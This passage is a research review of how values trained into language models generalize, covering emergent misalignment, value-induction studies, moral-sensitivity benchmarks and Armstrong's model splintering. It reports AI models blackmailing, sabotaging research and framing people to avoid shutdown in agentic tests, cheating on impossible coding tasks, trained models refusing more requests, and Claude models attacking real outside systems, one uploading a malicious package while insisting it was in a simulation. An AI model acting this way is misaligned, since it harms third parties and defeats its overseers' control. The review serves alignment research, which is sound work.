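Suppose a model scores 0.6 for consideration towards third parties. If training on honest feedback raises this to 0.7, then G = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the training lowers it to 0.45, then G = −0.15/0.6 = −0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of its original score. Near the ends of the scale, equal changes in score can give very different values of G. From 0.9, a rise of 0.05 gives G = 0.5, but a fall of 0.05 gives only about −0.06. Ranking the effects by the plain difference a′ − a gave almost the same list, so this has little effect on the order of the results.

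Training Qwen-3-8B on pairs of answers produced an average G of 0.33 for the trained value and moved the other values up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half the intended effect. In the worst case, a model lost 79 per cent of its score for an untrained value.

Some of this effect may come from direct training on the second value. A pair of answers can illustrate several values, but Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to only one. Training on a pair from the honesty set might also reward directness, just as honesty and formality occurred together in the opening example.

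In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) built training sets for 15 values from existing data. Human readers found the intended value in 77 per cent of sampled answers on average, but in only 38 per cent of those meant to show empathy, perhaps because readers expect every chatbot to sound empathetic. Training on one value also made the models express related values more, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on any of the values made the models more validating and sycophantic.

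### Predicting which values will spread

Developers cannot train and test a separate model for every combination of values, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the side effects before training. They turned each value into a list of numbers and checked whether values with more similar lists had higher generalization scores. They measured this with a rank correlation, ρ, which compares only the order of the results.

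Embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted how the effects of training spread (ρ = 0.05). Two values with similar descriptions can therefore have quite different effects in training. The best methods used activations and reached ρ = 0.45. One of them used the difference in average activations between answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. Ordinary text embeddings of such answers also predicted the spread much better than embeddings of descriptions did, so part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of definitions.

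A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking, since 0.45² is about 0.20. No method based on similarity alone could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training differ by direction. Suppose that training on honesty improves transparency by 0.5, while training on transparency improves honesty by only 0.1. A similarity measure has only one number for both effects. To find the highest correlation such a method could reach, Liu and colleagues replaced both scores in each pair with their average (0.3 in this example) and correlated the new table with the original, which gave 0.89. Predictions from similarity alone could therefore improve a lot, and a method that treated the two directions separately could in principle exceed 0.89.

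Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then put an answer that violated the set into the conversation, as if the model had written it. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when those values were more similar on the activation measure (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions again had no clear relationship with the outcome.

### What a shared value space would mean

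If two values have similar activations in a Qwen model, they probably do in an Olmo model too. When Liu and colleagues compared different models' tables of similarities, the average correlation was 0.84, which they describe as initial evidence of a *shared value space*.

Models could share an arrangement of values simply because they learned from much the same web text. The shared arrangement does not show that the models have the same priorities, that a direction found in one model would work in another, that people would arrange the values in the same way, or that the arrangement is morally sound.

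The effects of training depended more on the method than on the model. Generalization scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained by the same method, but at only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, even for the same base model. All models trained by one method also used the same examples for each value, which may partly explain their agreement. Training on two independently written sets of examples for each value would show how much of the pattern comes from the values themselves.

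### Transfer between survey topics

Training a model on opinions about some subjects also affects its answers on related ones. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, to match the answers that Americans gave in Pew Research Center surveys. If 54 per cent of people call education spending a top priority, the model should give that answer a probability of 54 per cent.

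Jo trained a version of the model on each of eight topics, including religion, gender and the environment, and tested it on the other topics. The model moved closer to public opinion in all but one combination of training and test topics. The largest gains came when a version trained on COVID-19 or politics was tested on trust in institutions, and when the version trained on technology was tested on the culture around it, such as online dating and social media.

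Some of the transfer may come from a change in the model's overall confidence, since becoming more or less confident in all its answers can be enough to bring a model closer to survey results. In an earlier experiment with mixed topics, Jo adjusted the model's overall confidence once, without any fine-tuning, and the average distance from public opinion fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. A model that learned only the right level of confidence from questions about religion would therefore also improve on questions about technology.

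The experiment measures how well a model matches a population's opinions, not whether it makes good moral judgments, and a 1-billion-parameter model may not represent larger ones. Another version of the model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, unexpectedly started telling jokes without the punchline.

### Examples, principles and reasons

Developers can teach a model a value by showing the right behaviour, by stating a principle or by explaining why the behaviour is right. Anthropic compared these approaches after finding that its models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In these tests, the model acts as an agent with email and other tools, and can reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something unethical.

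In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In the training scenarios, the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions about ethics, and deleted the instructions before training. In these responses, the model usually discussed its values and explained its choice in the visible answer, as well as declining to misbehave. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

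A third kind of training data contained no tempted AI at all. It consisted of conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as a much larger set of explained scenarios:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
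| Resisting temptation, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Resisting temptation, with reasons, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The amount of data does not explain the gap between the methods, because results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 conversations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. The instructions behind the best set also told the model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so the responses may have differed in other ways. Claude had rewritten each response in the advice data to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate rose to 19 per cent, but the rewriting could have improved both the advice and the explanation. A stricter experiment would train another model on the best responses with the explanations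 deleted and the actions unchanged.

To teach principles, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the constitution, written to look like ordinary pre-training text. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures can't be compared with those in the table because they come from a different starting point and cover only blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Liu and colleagues describe a related method from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses documents about a model following its written specification, so that later training on one part of the specification also improves how the model follows the rest.

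The evidence supports combining these approaches, as Kutasov and colleagues recommend, more clearly than it supports training on reasons alone. Even their data for teaching principles was mixed, because the stories showed characters' actions as well as their reasons.

The test scenarios were new to both models in the study, which had finished pre-training before Anthropic published them. Their theme, however, is familiar from science fiction, and the researchers think the original model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In the sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training may therefore have done more to stop the model from treating the test as a story than to teach it to judge an unfamiliar situation.

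In an older study, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues were more pessimistic about teaching by example. They fine-tuned small models on short moral situations with verdicts. On one dataset, having Mistral-7B name the moral concern before giving its verdict raised the overlap between its answers and the reference verdicts from 0.23 to 0.46. But they argue that such models succeed on a new case only after learning very similar ones.

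Similar wording does not easily explain Anthropic's results, because advice to a user about a copyright dispute looks very different from an agent's decision about blackmail. The cases may still be similar in the model's activations, which the study did not compare. The success also has limits, since *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in new scenarios.

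### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a value without showing it a good answer. The model tries out responses and receives a reward for the better ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and avoiding unnecessary risk (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026).

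In their clearest test of whether trained values carry over to other subjects, researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. On a test that gives models an opportunity to cheat on impossible programming tasks, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where a higher score means less cheating. In the opposite experiment, training that excluded health and science improved results on health tests.

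Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the model had improved simply because the new conversations were interesting or difficult, whatever the reward. They used a broader set of conversations from twelve fields. Rewarding beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten tests. Rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of them. The improvement therefore depended more on what was rewarded than on the subject of the conversations.

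Part of the change was greater caution. The model trained in all twelve fields refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But on requests that both models answered, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

This is good evidence that a value can spread from one field to another, but weaker evidence about how models judge situations missing from all their training data. The tests were new to this stage of training, but pre-training text contains plenty about cheating and deception, so the rewards may have strengthened judgments the model had already learned there.

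### Narrow training with broad harmful effects

Training a model to behave badly in one situation can make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in a range of fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sport gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time when asked about other subjects.

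These results fit the argument about confounded values. Examples of insecure code could teach a model the narrower lesson of writing unsafe code or the broader one of harming the user, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. If the broader lesson is easier to learn, the model may apply it to questions about marriage or money.

Later work shows that emergent misalignment is far from certain. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and preserved over 90 per cent of task performance. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that stopping early removed the effect in one model but only hid it in another.

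Small details can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost at once largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, depending on when they were saved.

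The kind of harm a model does depends on the data it was trained on. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why the harm spreads beyond the training examples. Some think the training strengthens a harmful character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. Others think the model picks up the intent behind the examples, or that the training process favours broad changes.

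Training on good behaviour might protect a model against these effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. The score on a general alignment test fell by 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for one that had been rewarded for beneficial traits. Only the second model had received reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from the extra training rather than from the traits.

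## Recognising an unfamiliar case and finding what matters in it

Suppose a company asks its AI assistant to delete the stored files of everyone who left this month. One of them has a brain implant that backs up to the company's server. A model that values privacy and care could still delete this person's memories, because the backup looks like any other folder on the list. The model has to notice that this deletion is unusual before its values can affect what it does.

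In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Stuart Armstrong (2026) divides an agent's task in such a case into three steps. First, the agent has to recognise that the case is unfamiliar in a way that bears on values. An unknown file format, for example, would be unfamiliar without affecting anybody's interests. Second, the agent has to work out which features should now decide the case, such as whether the former employee needs the backup to remember their own life. Third, it has to reach a verdict and criticise it, repeating the steps and using feedback from others. Armstrong calls this skill *value generalisation* and proposes a research programme or a company to build it into AI systems.

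### When a concept stops fitting

*Model splintering* is Armstrong's term for when the concepts an agent uses to describe the world stop fitting. This can happen because the world has changed, because the agent has come to understand it differently, or because the agent has discovered an option it did not know it had. The agent cannot observe splintering directly and has to infer it from observations that seem odd.

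One of Armstrong's examples is smiling as a sign of happiness. Imagine an AI system that manages patients' implants and has the goal of keeping the patients happy. It cannot measure happiness, so it counts smiles. Suppose that half the patients are happy at any time, and that 90 per cent of the happy ones and 20 per cent of the others smile during a check-up. The probability that a smiling patient is happy is then

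P(happy | smile) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

A software update now lets the implants stimulate facial muscles. If the system makes every patient smile, both percentages become 100, and the probability falls to 0.5, where it was before anyone looked at the patient's face. The smile count is then at its maximum but no longer carries any information about happiness.

In ordinary life, smiling goes together with a feeling, certain hormones, changes in the brain and what people report about themselves. To get from "smiling" to "happiness", an agent has to learn how these are connected and which of them can change without the others. Armstrong suggests that if a measure suddenly becomes very easy to increase, it may only be a stand-in for the real goal.

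Factual concepts also splinter, but Armstrong argues that they are easier to repair. Suppose an agent describes the world with a set of features F and pursues a goal U. After a splintering, factual generalisation has to supply new features F′ that still let the agent achieve U. Value generalisation has to supply both F′ and a new goal U′, because the old goal used concepts that no longer fit. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and abandon vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, because they only needed a better account of the world. An agent that is supposed to prevent suffering cannot abandon that concept when it fits badly. It has to work out what now counts as suffering, and observation alone will not settle that. Brain scans might show exactly what happens when a doctor deletes the memory of a painful operation, but not whether the deletion makes the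 pain matter less.

This argument shows that extending a value takes a kind of decision that extending a factual concept does not, but the value is not always the harder part. Learning what a new painkiller does may take years, while nobody doubts that relieving pain is good. People have also given up some moral concepts. They abandoned the family honour that duels were supposed to defend because they came to think it did not matter, not because it failed to predict anything.

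### Whether models lack the skill

Armstrong believes that people have a general ability to cope with new situations, and that current language models lack it and will probably not develop it. One piece of evidence is a test based on an old story, in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable a disguised version in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing, and a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude argued that the fellow was human. It mentioned Diogenes but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

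This is weak evidence. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, and most readers would probably also take a "fellow" to be a person. Without answers from people, the example cannot show that people have an ability the model lacks.

Models may also acquire the skill as they grow. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to become capable of extending human concepts by default, since a system that is better than people at everything would be better at this too. He worries more about whether such a system would be disposed to use the ability as people would want. Armstrong's proposal still applies if Carlsmith is right, because a model could know what people would conclude about a new case and still pursue something else. Armstrong thinks that if models do gain the skill as they grow, building it into their goals early becomes more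 urgent.

Existing evidence does not settle the dispute, and it is hard to say what would. When a model fails on an unfamiliar case, its developers can add similar cases to the training data, and the next model succeeds. Optimists see a growing skill, while sceptics reply that the case is no longer unfamiliar. Armstrong acknowledges that both sides can read the record as confirmation. Armstrong's example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Training it on more photographs of wolves without snow would correct the mistake, but only by making those pictures familiar. A fairer test would use a new batch of cases for each generation of models and search the training data for close matches. If failures became rarer from batch to batch, and no developer had trained on the earlier batches, the skill itself would be improving.

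A different objection is that individual people may not have this ability either. When a new kind of dispute arises, a court rules on it, others argue about the ruling, and norms gradually form around the result. If a court decides that employers may not delete implant logs, people may soon find this obvious and believe they would have seen it for themselves. On this view, comparing one model with one person overlooks how people extend their values to new cases. It implies that a model should check whether an institution has already settled the question and, if none has, choose something that people can later reverse. But courts still depend on the first two steps. Somebody has to see that the rules for company phones may not fit an implant, and lawyers have to argue about which differences matter.

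### Principles that agree until a case is unusual

Even an agent that notices a splintering may have several reasonable ways to extend its values. In Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander explains why with a fact about correlated quantities. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, yet the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. If two bell-shaped measures have a correlation of 0.9, the share of randomly chosen pairs of people that they rank in the same order is

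1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π ≈ 0.86

For most purposes, "strong" can therefore mean either measure. Champions all score highly on both, and the differences between them are small, so one can easily have stronger arms while another has a stronger grip.

Alexander finds the same pattern in surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when the question is about positive emotions, and African countries when it is about meaning. A child might learn the word "happy" from two examples, a millionaire with a loving family who is happy and a prisoner in constant pain who is not. Those examples fit every definition, so the child cannot learn from them whether a contented Finn or a cheerful Costa Rican is happier. The child will still have an opinion, perhaps because of some accident in how they learned the word.

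Moral principles can diverge in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they would want very different things if they could rearrange the universe. Alexander finds the comparison to correlated strengths too mild, because the best world by one principle may be an abomination by another. He prefers to compare the principles to San Francisco's train lines. Several lines share the same track through the city and under the bay, and passengers can take any of them until the lines split and run to opposite ends of the region. Alexander also finds this conflict within one person, since someone whose intuitions have always followed two principles at once may be repelled by the worlds that both would lead to.

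Brain implants could plausibly produce such a split. Relieving suffering, telling the truth and doing what a patient asks usually agree in a doctor's ordinary work. Suppose a grieving father asks a doctor to edit his implant's memory log so that he believes his dead daughter moved abroad. The edit would relieve his suffering and grant his request, but leave him deceived for the rest of his life. A model may have learned from thousands of medical cases in which the three principles agreed, but, as with honesty and formality, those cases would not show which should prevail here.

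A reply in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* accepts that pushing things to extremes tends to increase moral disagreement, but lists factors that reduce it. Not all correlations break down at the extremes, human brains are very similar, and people have converged a lot on morality even though modern life is already extreme by our ancestors' standards. People can also negotiate compromises between conflicting values. Moreover, an unfamiliar case need not be extreme. An employer who deletes an implant's log may violate every common moral principle, although nobody has written about such a case. The father's case shows that principles can diverge in coherent but unfamiliar situations, but how often they do is an empirical question.

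### Reflective equilibrium

When principles and intuitions conflict, philosophers move back and forth between them, revising whichever has less support, until the two fit together. They call the result *reflective equilibrium*. Carlsmith compares this process to a model's generalization beyond its training data. People's settled judgments and practices are like the data, and philosophy partly consists of extending them to cases they do not cover.

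To apply this method to the implant log, a manager might start with the principle that whoever owns a device may delete what is on it, which fits company phones. But the principle would also let the employer erase someone's memories, which most people would reject. The manager could add an exception for data that somebody needs to remember their own life. This exception would also protect an employee's diary on a company laptop, though, and companies routinely wipe laptops. The manager must then either narrow the exception to records that nobody can replace or conclude that companies have been wiping laptops too casually.

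Reflective equilibrium allows a person to reject some of the judgments they started with, whereas ordinary machine learning usually treats its training examples as correct. In Carlsmith's example, somebody who always thought that eating meat was fine decides on reflection that it is wrong. A model that only reproduced the pattern in people's existing verdicts could not make this kind of change, though one that also learned from people's arguments for changing their minds might.

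Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to extend values to a new case. On whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, different ways of extending the same values may lead to different verdicts, and there may be no fact outside those values that settles which is right. People can still care a great deal that an AI system extends their values in *their* way. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, but admits that different humans would do it differently. Training for this is difficult because ethical conclusions cannot be checked by experiment, and wide agreement does not prove them right.

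An AI's thinking would not have to match human thinking perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it counts, and Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of a person and an AI. An AI that treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour is also less likely to reach strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible, and it can often ask people about them. Manipulation is the exception that concerns Carlsmith most. A far more intelligent AI adviser could influence people in ways they do not understand, so it would have to extend the concept correctly in cases where people could not check the result.

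### Noticing that something is unusual

Armstrong thinks that recognising an unfamiliar case would be useful even by itself, because the model could then stop or consult a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models the option of handing over a case instead of deciding it. The cases included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models handed over 68 to 98 per cent of these dilemmas with an additional hint, and 71 to 100 per cent without it.

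The study concludes that models recognise the uncertainty of ethical dilemmas. But the dilemmas it used are among the most discussed on the internet, so a model could have learned that this *type* of question is controversial. The backup in the folder list has none of the usual signs of a dilemma. To show that a model recognises unfamiliarity, researchers would have to find that it escalates unfamiliar cases more often than familiar ones that are equally contested. A model that escalated every case would pass a test made up only of hard ones, but it would be useless as an assistant.

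Recognising an unfamiliar case also depends on how a model interprets the signs it sees. In September 2026, Anthropic reassessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they pursued the task recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. An internal research model first concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, but stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real. Claude Opus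 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the incidents suggest that getting better at detecting unusual signs would not be enough if a model explains them away to finish its task.

### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested how well models find what matters in a moral case by comparing cases that point out the relevant features with cases that do not. A typical test case leaves out irrelevant detail, uses words such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a choice between two actions.

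In the first experiment, six models and a group of non-experts responded to twelve published cases of this kind. They named up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among those features by importance, gave reasons, recommended an action and listed further information that might matter. Then 590 people compared pairs of responses without having to judge whether the verdict was correct.

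The second experiment used twelve cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one case, Ethan visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train passes and Ethan is tall. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him, and boxes cover the floor. Ethan turns down the home and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him to keep quiet about it. The text never mentions neglect, so the reader has to work out why Ethan might have to do more. The researchers also collected answers to these cases from professional moral philosophers.

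They estimated a score β for each model, with the non-experts at zero. The chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the non-expert's is then 1/(1 + e^(−β)). For naming the relevant features, the estimates imply these chances:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
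| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than non-experts at weighing the features of the new cases. No model did clearly better or worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that ordinary tests overestimate models' moral skill because the models don't have to do the hardest part themselves.

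The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The two experiments used different stories, non-experts and assessors, so the models' scores could also have fallen because the human answers were better the second time. The researchers also compared each model's first response with selected human answers, choosing the best of four to six for each published case and making a similar selection for the new ones. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts, which might mean that expertise does not help or that the assessors could not recognise it. A stricter experiment would give each model the same story with and without loaded words and irrelevant details, and compare its answers.

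The new cases are also less unfamiliar than they sound. Their text came from an unpublished source, so its absence from the training data is only presumed, and many of the situations are common, such as a dying grandmother who asks a relative to switch off her life support, a pregnant teenager and a child who steals chewing gum. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models can find what matters in a cluttered description, not in a kind of situation missing from their training data. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues proposed a different test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026). It needs neither costly human answers nor a language model as judge. They avoided using a model as judge because one that misses relevant features would be poor at judging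 whether another had found them.

Irrelevant details can also affect the verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed unrelated text or images before moral questions from existing collections. When this material was emotional, it could shift models' judgments by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits had little effect, but their added details were single neutral sentences of at most 20 tokens. Models may therefore ignore trivial details and still respond to irrelevant ones that are emotional.

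A more demanding test checks whether a model both ignores irrelevant details and responds sensibly to relevant ones. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. The researchers worded the scenario five ways, keeping the facts and figures the same. They also varied the harm across five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

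Either choice was defensible, so Libert and colleagues did not score models on which one they made. They expected a coherent model to make the same choice in all five wordings. As the harm grew, the model could keep its choice or change it once, but it should not switch back. No model was coherent in all three jobs, and coherence in one did not predict coherence in another. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points at the same level of harm.

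That figure comes from the most extreme of many comparisons, so it does not describe a typical model. But the facts were the same under both wordings, so a model that acts almost every time under one and almost never under the other cannot be basing its choice on them. Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Three scenarios are too few to support such a broad claim, but they are enough to show that a model can contain extensive knowledge of ethics and still base its decisions on the wrong features.

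### Knowing the considerations and using them

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the pessimism has gone too far. Seth Lazar also co-wrote the study by Kilov and colleagues, but the new paper re-examines MoReBench, in which philosophers wrote a scoring checklist for each dilemma. Models' free answers met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because a good answer does not have to mention everything on a philosopher's list. They asked the models to write checklists too, and measured how much of the philosophers' content these contained:

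| Model | Free answer | Model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

In a further comparison across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than MoReBench's instructions allowed. After language models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for free answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

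This is good evidence that the models can list most of the considerations in a well-described dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can tell which ones matter. A model with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so models may score well by making general points that suit nearly any dilemma. Many of the models' extra points were like this, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, while the philosophers contributed more about general duties and about effects on careers, institutions and relationships. Making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet, which could raise scores without any better reasoning. Chiu et al. had told the philosophers to reward key considerations and to penalise irrelevant factors and unwarranted assumptions, and a long list is more likely to include the key considerations than to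 avoid the penalties.

The two studies are compatible. A model may produce an excellent list of what matters in a dilemma when asked for one, yet overlook the thin children in a story about a cat. Zhu and Lazar accept that models could still fail in messier settings where they have to find the relevant features themselves. The assistant with the list of folders is in such a setting, because nobody has told it there is a moral question.

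### Asking for missing facts

Sometimes the description leaves out a feature that matters. Suppose a doctor may edit a patient's memory log only if the patient asked for the edit and it is either reversible or backed up by a copy. A model that learns that the patient did not ask needs no more information. If the patient did ask, the model must find out whether the edit is reversible and, if it isn't, whether a copy exists, so it needs at most three answers.

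*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The paper calls a set of unknown facts *sufficient* if learning them would always determine the answer, and *k* is the size of the smallest such set. For the memory log, *k* is 3. Models could ask for one fact at a time and had to decide when to stop.

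The models usually recognised that something was missing, but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Performance fell as more facts were missing, and telling the models how many were missing helped only slightly. They often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. When the researchers supplied all the missing facts in the logic problems, the models answered correctly, so they could do the reasoning but did not ask for the facts they needed.

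A model can also answer correctly by luck. In an earlier medical test that Huang and colleagues cite, a model with 30 billion parameters answered about 60 to 70 per cent of questions correctly from the incomplete descriptions alone. A moral test that scored only verdicts could likewise reward a model for guessing that the patient had consented. That guess is right for most operations in the training data but may be wrong for an unusual one.

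None of the problems was moral, and the results may not carry over. The rules of logic determine exactly which facts are sufficient, but people may disagree about whether the existence of a copy matters in a new moral case, so a model has to choose the relevant features before it can identify the missing facts. The models looked better when Kilov and colleagues tested them on moral cases. Four of the six were better than non-experts at listing further relevant information for the published cases, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was also better for the new ones. But the instructions explicitly requested such a list, and a model that is good at naming missing facts on request might still give a verdict without them when a user just asks what to do.

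### Options that nobody offered

A description can also leave out the best course of action. If a manager asks whether to delete or keep the former employee's backup, a model could suggest giving the employee a copy before deleting it. It could also point out that the log records conversations with other people, who have their own interests. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *compromise*, which preserves something important from both original options, from a *reframing*, which introduces a new principle, an overlooked person or a different time frame. Reframing is close to Armstrong's second step because it changes which features decide the case.

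Choi and colleagues added one option of each kind to 307 dilemmas based on film plots and on risky situations that AI systems might face. People and 15 models then chose among the four options. Both often preferred the compromise to either original option, but the models' choices depended heavily on who had written the new options:

| Who chose | Chose a new option written by people | Chose a new option written by GPT-5 |
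|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models, average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could explain some of this gap. But people chose new options at almost the same rate in both sets, so this is less likely. The models may have responded to something in GPT-5's writing that people did not care about, such as its style, rather than to the moral merits of the options.

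Models were good at inventing alternatives as well as choosing them. Evaluators generally preferred the alternatives written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to those written by people, though the models' better-structured suggestions tended to be less practical. This is encouraging for cases where both obvious options are bad. However, the instructions told the models exactly what kind of alternative to produce, and the dilemmas came from existing films and a published dataset. The models were not tested on whether they would propose a copy of the backup without being asked, in a case that nobody had presented as a dilemma.
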